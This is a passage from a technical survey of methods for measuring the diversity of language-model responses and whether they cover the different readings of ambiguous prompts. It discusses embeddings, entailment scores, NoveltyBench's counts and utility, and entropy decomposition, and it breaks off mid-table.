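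*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negated sentences with lightly altered ones that kept the original meaning. Some embedding models separated the two groups well, but others placed the negated sentences closer to the originals than the altered ones. The test also detected the difference less reliably as sentences grew longer, which is a concern for paragraph-length responses.

*The Sound of Absence* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on scope, from two models that embed both text and audio. When the researchers changed which sound a description negated (for instance, from "rain without thunder" to "thunder without rain"), the two versions had a similarity of 0.70 in one model and 0.90 in the other. The embeddings captured which sounds the text mentioned better than they captured which one was absent.

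Switching to a specialised embedding model may not help. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested whether cosine distance could detect different approaches to the same maths problem. It could not do so reliably with any of the four embedding models tested, two of which were designed for code. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that cosine matching can miss changes such as those in attachment, scope and negation, but that training models to be sensitive to such changes makes them generalise less well as search tools.

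This evidence is only indirect for SQL because it comes from sentences, sound descriptions and maths solutions. An evaluator can test an embedding model on the film request by adding a third query that keeps the brackets but lists thrillers before horror films. This query means the same as the original bracketed one, so their embeddings should be closer to each other than either is to the embedding of the query without brackets. Comparing query results, as AMBROSIA does, makes this test unnecessary.

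### Checking whether responses imply one another

Entailment models compare meaning more directly. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, compare every pair of responses in both directions. They score a contradiction as 1, an entailment as −1 and a neutral pair as 0, then add the scores to get the set's diversity.

Suppose three replies to "Did the police identify a suspect?" are "They named him", "They gave his name" and "They never named him". The first two entail each other, which contributes −2. The third contradicts each of the others in both directions, which contributes 4, so the total is 2.

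Entailment-based scoring works poorly for many ambiguous prompts because answers to different readings can all be true. In the Abg-CoQA passage, the police had named the suspect and CNN had not. If a model answers "yes" in one response and "no" in another, the score is 2. If it gives the clearer answers "the police named him" and "CNN did not name him", the score is 0 because neither statement implies or contradicts the other.

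Stasaski and Hearst also tried counting neutral pairs as 1, which would raise the second score to 2. But any unrelated remark would then also count as diversity. In a test of whether scores could detect differences in content, this change reduced the correlation from 0.59 to 0.24.

Another approach, used in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), groups two responses together only if each entails the other in the context of the question. To save time, it compares each new response with just one member of each existing group. The paper uses the groups to compute semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, but an evaluator can also simply count them.

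Suppose four responses to "Who issued CD Special?" are "the bank", "it was the bank", "the branch" and "both the bank and the branch". The first two entail each other, so they form one group. The last entails each of the others, but none of them entails it, so it forms its own group. With "the branch", that makes three groups, one for each listed reading. Requiring entailment in both directions avoids matching "both the bank and the branch" to "the bank".

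The same strictness can separate responses that differ only in detail. "Cairo" and "Cairo, on the Nile" would form two groups because the first does not mention the river. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) criticizes mutual entailment for this reason and proposes mean cosine similarity instead. That measure again has trouble with small but important changes.

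For short factual answers, grouping by mutual entailment seems to work well. *Semantic Uncertainty* reports that its entailment model agreed with human labels on 92.7% of pairs from one dataset and 95.5% from another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared entailment and embedding methods with human groupings, and no method did best on every measure. Neither test measured whether the groups corresponded to readings of the prompt.

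*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) leaves coding tasks out of its entailment scores because entailment has no clear meaning for programs. NoveltyBench still groups outputs, but it uses a classifier trained for that purpose instead of a general entailment model.

### Form and content: Tevet and Berant's tests

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) presents tests of what diversity scores measure. It distinguishes between diversity of form (how something is said) and diversity of content (what is said). In one example, someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really" differ in content, while "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" differ mainly in form.

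Their content test uses three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt. For each of 100 contexts per task, a crowdworker wrote five responses that were as different as possible, then picked one of them and rephrased it five times. Both sets vary in wording but only the first varies in content, so a good measure of content diversity should score the first set higher.

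In a second test, language models generated sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Tevet and Berant checked how closely each score followed the temperature. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. The human score is the average of ten people's ratings of each set.

| Test and score | Story endings | Reddit replies | Prompt completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
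| Content: embeddings (Sentence-BERT) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Content: human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Temperature: distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Temperature: embeddings (Sentence-BERT) | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Temperature: human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Distinct-n tracked temperature more closely than human judgments did, but it was much worse at detecting differences in content. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mainly changes form. Validating distinct-n only against temperature would have made it look like an excellent score.

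Embeddings came closer to human ratings, though the gap depended on the task and was small for Reddit replies. There, with the best possible cut-off, embeddings distinguished sets with high content diversity from sets with low content diversity 79% of the time, compared with 81% for people and 67% for distinct-n. Tevet and Berant then selected sets on which distinct-n gave no useful information. On a sample of these, correlations were 0.60 to 0.75 for embeddings and 0.70 to 0.84 for people.

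Stasaski and Hearst later ran their entailment score on the Reddit replies. A version weighted by the model's confidence reached 0.62 on the content test, close to the human ratings' score, but the difference from Sentence-BERT's 0.59 was not statistically significant. Newer embedding models also seem to do better than word counts. In a 22-person study reported in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), embedding distance tracked human judgments more closely than vocabulary did.

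Even a perfect content score would not measure coverage, because "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really" answer the same reading of the question.

### Low-quality responses can look diverse

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, examined how poor responses affect diversity scores. Their main task gives a model a few words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park", and asks for sentences that use all of them sensibly. They had three language models write four sentences for each of 1,497 groups of words.

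They then made some sets less diverse by replacing sentences with paraphrases of others in the set. They made low-quality sets by asking for nonsensical sentences or by shuffling words. The table shows average scores for sets from GPT-4-turbo. In every column, higher values mean more diversity.

| Set of four sentences | 100 − self-BLEU | Mean cosine distance (×100) | Vendi Score ($q = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
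| Original | 79.5 | 26.8 | 2.67 |
| Two originals and two paraphrases of one of them | 63.3 | 17.5 | 2.08 |
| Nonsensical | 81.0 | 42.0 | 2.59 |
| All words shuffled | 96.8 | 27.6 | 2.72 |

All three scores fell when paraphrases replaced original sentences. But shuffling the words raised all three, self-BLEU by a lot and the others only slightly. Nonsensical sentences had a much higher mean cosine distance than sensible ones.

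To compare the scores, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the diversity of pairs of sets and checked how often each score ranked the two sets in the same order. On high-quality sets, self-BLEU matched GPT-4o's ranking 73.5% of the time and the Vendi Score with embeddings matched it 80.2% of the time. On low-quality sets, self-BLEU fell to 27.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the Vendi Score stayed at 81.1%.

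Based on this evidence, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala recommend content-based scores. GPT-4o's ratings are a reasonable standard, since they agreed with five human annotators 80.6% of the time on a sample of high-quality pairs. But GPT-4o was told not to count nonsense as real diversity, which probably explains part of self-BLEU's poor result. The comparisons also always paired sets of similar quality, so the 81.1% does not show that the Vendi Score would be higher for sensible sentences than for nonsense, and the table suggests that it often would not be.

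Nonsense can raise a diversity score, just as the film response that ignored the budget can, so an evaluator has to remove faulty responses first. People and language models can make the opposite mistake and underrate the diversity of poorly written sets. Tevet and Berant found this in a pilot with human raters, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports the same tendency in a language model used as a judge.

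### Length and the choice of embedding model

Text length can distort embedding scores as well as scores based on word counts. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and calculated the mean cosine similarity between comments at each length.

| Embedding model | Similarity at 10 words | Similarity at 150 words | Random pairs of comments |
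|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 | 0.924 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.520 |
| mpnet | Between 0.125 and 0.151 at all lengths | | 0.111 |

The longer versions looked more alike under DeBERTa and BGE, although they came from the same comments. The last column also shows that a similarity of 0.5 means little unless the embedding model is known, since it would be typical of unrelated comments under BGE but unusually high under mpnet.

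Such effects can produce false findings. Liu had reported that conservative users' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberal users' comments changed much less. Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any real change in content. The replacement data still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that the cause may be how models average over a text whose meaning shifts, rather than length itself. In either case, an evaluator should compare responses of similar length.

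An evaluator can apply the same replacement test to models' responses by swapping each response for a random one of the same length from another prompt. If the difference between two models' diversity scores stays the same, it is not evidence about which readings the models cover.

The choice of embedding model also determines which differences a diversity score measures. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With a model trained to represent meaning, the mean distance was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for language models. With a model trained to represent style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for language models.

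How well a score detects variety can depend on the embedding model, even among models trained to represent meaning. Su and colleagues found that mean cosine distance detected variety poorly with two of their embedding models but reasonably well with a third. Using several scores with the same embeddings does not solve this. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), three embedding scores ranked systems in nearly the same order, but all three could miss the same differences in meaning.

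Removing irrelevant text before embedding the responses may help more. *More Is Not More* (2026) first extracts the opinions from each response, so that remarks such as "I agree with your point" do not affect the distances. This step had a precision of 98.2% in human checks of 398 samples. An evaluator could extract the reading that each response follows and embed only that. The distances would then reflect readings more than style or length, though the embedding model might still miss a change of scope.

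## NoveltyBench and the count of distinct responses

NoveltyBench treats two responses as *functionally equivalent* if a user who has seen one would gain nothing from seeing the other. This yes-or-no judgment replaces a measure of the distance between them. For example, five differently worded recommendations of the same Toyota are equivalent, but "Cairo" and "Nairobi" are not. The main score, distinct_k, is the number of groups of equivalent responses among k samples.

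The definition depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs any one African capital gains nothing from a second, so treating "Cairo" and "Nairobi" as different assumes that the user would welcome alternatives. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not establish how much variety users want. They think a consistent recommendation may be preferable for the question about the best car.

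### The prompts

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues compiled 100 by hand, in four groups: random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), factual questions with many correct answers, creative writing, and matters of opinion. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. To select them, the researchers removed unsafe prompts, limited repetition from the same internet address, and used GPT-4o to check that each prompt allowed several valid responses, was in English, asked for ordinary language rather than code or images, and made a single clear request.

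The instructions to GPT-4o give "recommend a reliable espresso machine" as an example of a clear request and "espresso machine" as an example of an unclear one. A person who types only "espresso machine" might want shopping advice, an explanation of how the machine works or help repairing one. The filter therefore rejects the kind of prompt a coverage test needs, and the rule against code would exclude all of AMBROSIA. Some unclear prompts still passed the filter, such as "Value yourself as a star, sun, and a tall man," but NoveltyBench mostly counts different answers to a single reading of a prompt.

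Eight people from the researchers' institution also answered each of the 100 curated prompts. When asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, they gave seven different names, while five samples from GPT-4o contained two. The eight people had similar backgrounds, so answers from a broader group would probably have varied more.

### From ten samples to two scores

An evaluator sends each prompt to the model ten times, independently, at temperature 1. A classifier then sorts the responses one at a time. The first response starts a class. For each later response, the program picks a random member of every existing class, and the classifier judges whether the new response is equivalent to it. The response joins a class whose member it matches, and starts a new class if it matches none. If $c_i$ is the class of the $i$-th response,

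$$\text{distinct}_k = \left|\{c_1, \dots, c_k\}\right|$$

A second score, utility_k, also takes account of quality. It imagines a user who reads the responses in order and, after each one, carries on to the next with probability $p$, called patience:

$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} u_i \, p^{\,i-1}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

The set $F$ contains the positions of the responses that start a new class, so a repeat adds nothing to the utility. The quality score $u_i$ ranges from 1 to 10 and comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. The denominator is the sum of all $k$ weights, so the highest possible utility is 10.

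Zhang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.8, so the imagined user reads about 4.5 of the ten responses on average. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times has a utility of 2.24, because the nine repeats add nothing. Ten different responses of quality 3 have a utility of 3, so utility can favour varied but poor responses over one excellent response repeated.

### A worked sequence

GPT-4o's five responses to the Fields Medal prompt named Maryam Mirzakhani, Terence Tao and then Mirzakhani three more times. Suppose that each has a quality of 8. With five samples, the denominator is $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096 \approx 3.362$. The first response has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.8, and the repeats add nothing:

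$$\text{utility}_5 = \frac{8 + 0.8 \times 8}{3.362} = 4.28$$

The table shows what happens to both scores if the order changes or the classifier makes one mistake.

| Case | distinct_5 | utility_5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sorting | 2 | 4.28 |
| Tao comes last instead of second | 2 | 3.35 |
| The fourth response wrongly starts a new class | 3 | 5.50 |
| Tao wrongly joins Mirzakhani's class, and later responses join it too | 1 | 2.38 |

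The third case shows a mistake a classifier might realistically make, which is to treat the date as new information because the fourth response added that Mirzakhani won "in 2014". This error raises the count by half and the utility by more than a quarter.

In the last case, the outcome depends on chance. After the error, the class contains one response about Mirzakhani and one about Tao. The program compares the third response, which is about Mirzakhani, with a random member of this class. Half the time it picks the one about Tao. The classifier would then correctly judge the two to be different, and the third response would start a second class. If the classifier makes no further mistakes, there is a 75% chance that one of the last three responses will start a second class. The count would then be 2, which is correct, even though the responses are grouped wrongly.

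Order can also change distinct_k when a response overlaps with two others. Suppose one response recommends the RAV4, another recommends the Honda Civic, and a third recommends either. The classifier might match the third with each of the others. If the two single recommendations come first, they start two classes and the count is always 2. If the RAV4 response comes first and the response recommending either car comes second, they form one class. The program then compares the Civic response with one of those two at random, so the count is 1 half the time and 2 otherwise.

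The same problem would arise with the request for horror films and thrillers. A response that gives the queries for both readings overlaps with a response that gives only one, but the procedure has to put each response in only one class.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.76 distinct responses out of ten, and GPT-4o gave 2.88. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave 6.74. Smaller models usually had higher counts than larger ones from the same family. The models are now old, but researchers still use these results for comparison.

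The leaderboard on the NoveltyBench website lists counts of 2.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.88 for GPT-4o and 7.74 for Llama 3.2 1B, each exactly one higher than the figure above. The utility scores for GPT-4o and Llama are the same in both places. An early version of the scoring probably counted one class too many for every prompt. Inspect Evals, a public collection of model evaluations, includes an independent re-implementation of Zhang and colleagues' test that supports the lower figures. The re-implementation gave GPT-4o mini a count of 2.62, close to the paper's 2.65 and well below the leaderboard's 3.65.

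Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, report scores for four newer models.

| Model | Tested | distinct_10 | utility_10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2025 | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Mercury-2 | 2026 | 2.47 | 2.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 2026 | 2.93 | 3.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2026 | 3.23 | 3.31 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 2026 | 3.71 | 3.43 |

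The newer models still repeat themselves on most samples. Even Nemotron-3 Super gives fewer than four distinct responses in ten samples. None of the four models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the table is weak evidence about whether the leading models' responses have become more varied.

Llama 3.2 1B has by far the highest count but a lower utility than GPT-4o, because its responses are worse. From the formula, the average quality of the new responses (weighted by position) must have been above 6 for GPT-4o and below 5.3 for Llama, whatever order they came in. Many of Llama's extra classes therefore consist of responses that a user would not want.

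Utility scores are harder to compare across papers than counts are. When Inspect Evals tested GPT-4o mini, it used a different reward model and got a utility of 3.55 instead of 3.11, although the counts almost matched. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and Nemotron-3 Super.

Readers also need to check the number of samples, because more samples can add classes but never remove them. A count out of eight will therefore tend to be lower than a count out of ten from the same model. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports NoveltyBench scores with eight samples. Zhang and colleagues used ten in their main results, but eight in their comparison with people and with other ways of prompting.

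### How often the classifier is right

Zhang and colleagues built the classifier by fine-tuning DeBERTa, a small language model, on 1,000 pairs of responses that people had labelled as equivalent or different. On another 100 pairs, it did better than word-overlap scores and fine-tuned OpenAI models. Its AUC was 0.81, which means that it ranks a random equivalent pair above a random non-equivalent pair 81% of the time.

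The paper gives two figures for its accuracy: 79% in the main text and 71.0% in an appendix. The appendix also reports an F1 of 0.811, which makes it possible to check them. If $TP$ is the number of equivalent pairs that the classifier identified and $E$ is its total number of errors, then

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + E}$$

The accuracy of 71.0% is probably a misprint. On 100 pairs it would mean 29 errors, and no whole number of true positives would then give an F1 of 0.811. The closest are 62, which gives 0.810, and 63, which gives 0.813. An accuracy of 79% would mean 21 errors, and 45 true positives would then give $90/111 = 0.811$.

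Later work supports the higher figure. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the original classifier on 100 held-out pairs and found it 79% accurate. A newer model trained on the same labels reached 78%. GPT-4o and o1-mini, which received only instructions, matched the human labels less often. With 100 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points.

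A classifier with 79% accuracy can distort the count substantially because sorting ten responses takes many comparisons. Suppose that it were wrong on 21% of all pairs, whether equivalent or different, and that its errors were independent. Ten equivalent responses, which should count as 1, would have an average count of about 2.1. Ten different responses, which should count as 10, would average about 5.4, because each new response could wrongly match any of the existing classes.

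The classifier's actual errors cannot be spread so evenly, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below this range and Llama 3.2 1B scored above it. Its accuracy must be above 79% on near-copies and on clearly different responses, and lower on pairs in between. This matters for ambiguous prompts, where two queries that follow different readings may differ only by a pair of brackets.

A further limitation is that a classifier may compare responses without the prompt, as the one in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* does. It can detect that "1933" and "1971" are different years, but it cannot determine whether they answer two readings of a question about the gold standard or whether one is wrong.

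### Which differences matter for which task

Jain and colleagues argue that no single notion of difference suits every prompt. Two solutions to a maths problem should reach the same answer but may use different methods, while two stories should differ in more than vocabulary. They divide tasks into eight categories, state what counts as a meaningful difference in each, and sort NoveltyBench's 100 curated prompts into these categories.

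| Category | Example | Meaningful difference | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" | None | 1 |
| Many correct answers | "Name one Spanish-speaking country." | A different correct answer | 16 |
| Random choice | "Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice." | A different option | 14 |
| Problem with one solution | "How many divisors does 196 have?" | A different method | 0 |
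| Problem with many solutions | Designing a comfortable, low-energy room | A different solution or method | 0 |
| Encyclopedia question | "Why is Isaac Newton famous?" | A different factual perspective | 2 |
| Creative writing | "Tell me a riddle." | Different creative elements | 23 |
| Advice or opinion | "What is a good Mother's day gift?" | A different view | 44 |

None of these categories is for prompts with several readings. The researchers call the second category "underspecified", by which they mean questions with many correct answers. Their example for the first category has two readings, since the largest Spanish-speaking country is Mexico by population but Argentina by area. An evaluator following the taxonomy would expect one answer and treat the other as unwanted variation.

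To test the taxonomy, Jain and colleagues recruited 22 people to label 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different". Half of the people saw only a general definition of a meaningful difference, and the other half also saw the taxonomy's definition for each task. The two groups' majority labels had a correlation of 0.90, so the taxonomy mostly matches distinctions that people draw without it.

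The researchers then compared automatic measures with the first group's labels. The measures included the NoveltyBench classifier, embedding distance, and three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet). The judges received the taxonomy's definition for the task. The researchers excluded maths-style problems because the annotators lacked the expertise, which left 15 pairs in each category.

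| Category | NoveltyBench classifier | Embeddings | Judges with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| One correct answer | 0.37 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Many correct answers | 0.13 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Random choice | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Problem with many solutions | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Encyclopedia question | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.87 |
| Creative writing | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
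| Advice or opinion | 0.51 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The classifier's lowest correlation, 0.13, was on questions with many correct answers, even though people agreed on 99% of the labels there. These are simple cases, such as two responses that name different countries. The correlation does not show whether the classifier mostly merged different answers or split identical ones, so distinct_k could be too low or too high on the 16 curated prompts of this kind.

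Fifteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.4 to 0.6 for that correlation. The true range is probably wider, because the pairs came from only five prompts. The overall results are more reliable, with intervals of 0.46 to 0.71 for the classifier and 0.69 to 0.85 for embeddings by the same approximation.

The study's design also favours the judges. Jain and colleagues produced the response pairs in three ways, two of which involved telling GPT-4o to vary its responses according to the taxonomy. Many pairs therefore differed in exactly the respect the judges were checking. The judges also received the correct category for each prompt. When models had to identify the category themselves, the three commercial models were right 82% to 86% of the time, while two smaller open models were right only 46% and 56% of the time.

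Even so, the judges beat embeddings by a wide margin on tasks with checkable answers, where a difference is simple to define. On creative writing and encyclopedia questions, some judges did no better than embeddings. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* had found that prompted models were worse than a trained classifier, but it prompted them to judge similarity in general. Together, the two results suggest that a judge's prompt should specify which kind of difference to look for.

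### What the count does not measure

A model can produce a high count of distinct responses without choosing fairly among its options. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to roll a 20-sided die, five samples gave 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. That is four distinct results out of a possible five, but all of them fall between 13 and 17. A fair die would stay within that range for five rolls only about once in 1,000 attempts.

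*UnpredictaBench* measures this failure directly. Its 448 problems ask for random outcomes, such as a draw from a named probability distribution or a possible output of a short program. The model answers each problem 100 times, and a statistical test checks whether the answers could plausibly have come from the correct distribution. In a comparison of seven models, Llama 3.2 1B had the highest NoveltyBench count but passed the test on only 2.8% of problems, compared with 35.7% for Nemotron-3 Super.

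Abaskohi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.21 between the two benchmarks' scores and take it as evidence that diversity alone is insufficient. Removing one model, Llama 3.2 1B, changes the correlation to about 0.58. Neither figure means much with so few models, but Llama 3.2 1B is a clear example of high variety with poor calibration.

distinct_k also ignores how often each class appears. A model that gives one answer nine times and another once has the same count as a model that gives each five times. For coverage this is partly an advantage, since recall also asks only whether the model reached a reading. But few users would ever see the first model's rare answer.

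Errors also raise the count, as with the film response that ignored the budget. Utility reduces the credit for a wrong answer without removing it, because the lowest quality score is 1. A reward model may also fail to penalize the mistake, since it predicts what people prefer and does not look up facts.

Finally, the count is not divided by the number of good answers a question has, so a distinct_10 of 3 might be excellent for a question with three good answers but poor for one with fifty.

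### Adapting the procedure to ambiguous prompts

An evaluator could keep NoveltyBench's independent samples but use prompts with several known readings, such as those in AMBROSIA or AmbigNQ, along with some unambiguous prompts. The evaluator would then sort the responses by which of the listed readings each one follows, instead of by functional equivalence.

Matching each response to a fixed list would remove the effect of order, because the result would no longer depend on a random member of an earlier class. The evaluator should allow a response to match several readings or none. Take five responses to the film request:

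| Response | Readings it follows |
|---|---|
| Query with brackets | Budget applies to both genres |
| The same query with the genres in reverse order | Budget applies to both genres |
| Query without brackets | Budget applies to thrillers only |
| Query that ignores the budget | None |
| Both queries, with an explanation of the choice | Both readings |

If the classifier made no errors, NoveltyBench's rule could sort the five responses into four classes, because only the first two are clearly equivalent, although the last overlaps with the others. Under the adapted rule, the responses cover both readings, so recall is 1.0. Four of the five responses match a reading on the list, and this fraction measures precision better here than the earlier formula $h/m$, which lowers the score for repeats that a model cannot avoid under independent sampling.

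The evaluator could also adapt utility_k to give credit the first time a response correctly answers the prompt under each reading. A patience of 0.8 would then be too high for an ordinary chatbot, where most people see one response. With patience close to 0, the score would depend almost entirely on the first response, so a model could do well only by addressing several readings at once or following the one users most often mean.

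If no list of readings exists, a judge can still group the responses by comparing them in pairs. The evaluator would ask it whether both responses interpret the request the same way, and tell it to ignore differences in the answer, level of detail and style. Someone would then have to read one response from each group and discard any group based on a misunderstanding of the prompt. The remaining groups would give the number of legitimate readings that appeared, but the evaluator would not know how many were missing.

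Before using such a judge, the evaluator should test whether it can tell a different reading from a different answer or wording. "Cairo" and "Nairobi" should count as the same reading, and so should two paraphrases of one query. The film queries with and without brackets should count as different readings. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that precise instructions would help, but their study did not test judges on this distinction. A few hundred labelled pairs from many prompts would give a much firmer estimate than 15 pairs from five prompts.

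## Variety among samples that adds no reading

Counting distinct answers would not measure coverage even if a classifier recognised every paraphrase, because the count can rise without a new reading. A model can give several correct answers under one reading, or several answers because it does not know which is right.

### How much of the variety comes from readings

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict a model's next answer. If the model gives answer $a$ with probability $p(a)$, the entropy of its answers in bits is

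$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

This is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, 1 if it gives two answers equally often, and $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ if it gives ten equally often.

Let $R$ be the reading that a response follows. If each answer reveals its reading, then

$$H(A) = H(R) + \sum_r p(r)\, H(A \mid R = r)$$

The first term is the entropy of the readings, and it is the only term that measures variety among readings. The second is the average entropy of the answers within each reading, weighted by how often the model follows that reading. The formula holds because choosing an answer is equivalent to choosing a reading and then an answer under it.

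Suppose a prompt has two readings. Model A always follows the first and gives ten equally likely answers under it. Model B splits evenly between the readings and gives one answer for each.

| | Entropy of answers | From readings | From answers within a reading | Average distinct answers in ten samples | Readings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.32 bits | 0 | 3.32 | 6.5 | 1 of 2 |
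| Model B | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2 of 2 |

Model A has over three times the entropy and over three times as many distinct answers, but it covers half as many readings.

If two readings share an answer, the entropy of answers can also be too low. Suppose a model splits evenly between the two release dates of the first Harry Potter film but answers "2001" every time. The entropy of its readings is 1 bit, but the entropy of its answers is 0. The general formula subtracts a third term for this, the uncertainty about the reading that remains once the answer is known:

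$$H(A) = H(R) + H(A \mid R) - H(R \mid A)$$

### When the variety comes from error

The second term does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" ten times and names the player each time:

| Player | Answer | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Clay Matthews III | 91.5 (correct) | 6 |
| Clay Matthews III | 89 (wrong) | 2 |
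| Clay Matthews III | 93 (wrong) | 1 |
| Clay Matthews Jr. | 69.5 (correct) | 1 |

The entropy of these answers is 1.57 bits. The choice of player contributes 0.47 bits, and uncertainty about the younger player's total contributes the other 1.10 bits, or about 70%.

Researchers who study uncertainty call variation that comes from a lack of knowledge "epistemic", and variation that more knowledge would not remove "aleatoric". The second category often combines ambiguous prompts with clear prompts that have many correct answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, separate the two. They wrote 539 sets of three questions, one for each source of variation:

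| Source of variation | Example |
|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | A question asking which football club first won three named European trophies |
| Several correct answers | "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." |
| Ambiguous prompt | The football question with "those tournaments" in place of the trophies' names |

Three open models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions. Their prompt included the instruction to "provide only the answer", so this rate is a poor guide to how they would behave in an ordinary conversation. Goloburda and colleagues also report that some models repeat one reading while others alternate between readings, so agreement among samples is weak evidence that a prompt is clear.

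The answers alone are not enough to identify the source of their variety. Suppose a model answers "Elsa" and "Anna" half the time each. Both answers are right if the question asks for any princess in *Frozen*, but "Anna" is wrong if it asks for the elder princess. The entropy of the answers is 1 bit in both cases.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They measure a model's error by how far its distribution of answers is from the correct one. For any model distribution over $K$ answers, the error is zero if the correct distribution is identical. But if the only correct answer is the one the model gives least often, the model gives it a probability of at most $1/K$, so the error is at least $\log K$. Any score calculated only from the model's distribution is the same in both cases.

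They then tested how well existing uncertainty scores rank questions by the size of a model's error. On trivia questions with one accepted answer, semantic entropy (the entropy of answers grouped by meaning) ordered 73% to 91% of question pairs correctly, depending on the model. On two sets of questions with several correct answers, it ordered 57% to 67% and 52% to 59% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

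This test's standard for the correct distribution is debatable. Tomov and colleagues estimated it by counting how often Wikipedia states each fact, which gave Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. A model that named them equally often would therefore have a small "error", although both answers are right. They also set aside ambiguity that a clarification could resolve, so their results are stronger evidence about variety within a reading than about variety between readings.

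Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) test ambiguous prompts more directly in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, using AmbigQA. Their example of an ambiguous question is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could be asking about dyslexia or anagrams. They grouped Llama 3.1 8B's sampled answers by meaning and used the number of groups to predict whether a question was ambiguous. This gave an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73, so the model may represent some ambiguity that its answers do not express. Some questions labelled unambiguous probably have readings that the annotators missed, which would lower all of these figures.

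*MAQA* (2024) reports that scores for predicting errors deteriorated much more on questions with many correct answers than on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions. One explanation is that a model often settles on one reading of an ambiguous question, so its samples vary little, but they vary widely when a prompt asks for any one item from a long list. If so, a count of distinct answers mostly reflects variety that is irrelevant to coverage.

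### Clarifying the prompt first

Researchers can separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge by changing the prompt. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, use three steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the prompt. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might specify that the country is the US.
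2. The model under test answers each clarified prompt several times.
3. The evaluator calculates the entropy of all these answers together, then subtracts the average entropy of the answers to each clarified prompt.

The result is high if the clarified prompts lead to different answers, which suggests that the original prompt was ambiguous. The subtracted average measures the variation that remains once the prompt is clear. For questions with one correct answer, that variation comes mostly from the model's lack of knowledge. The calculation has the same form as the earlier decomposition, with clarifications in place of readings.

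Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 Turbo giving ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.5.

| Score used to detect ambiguity | AUC |
|---|---|
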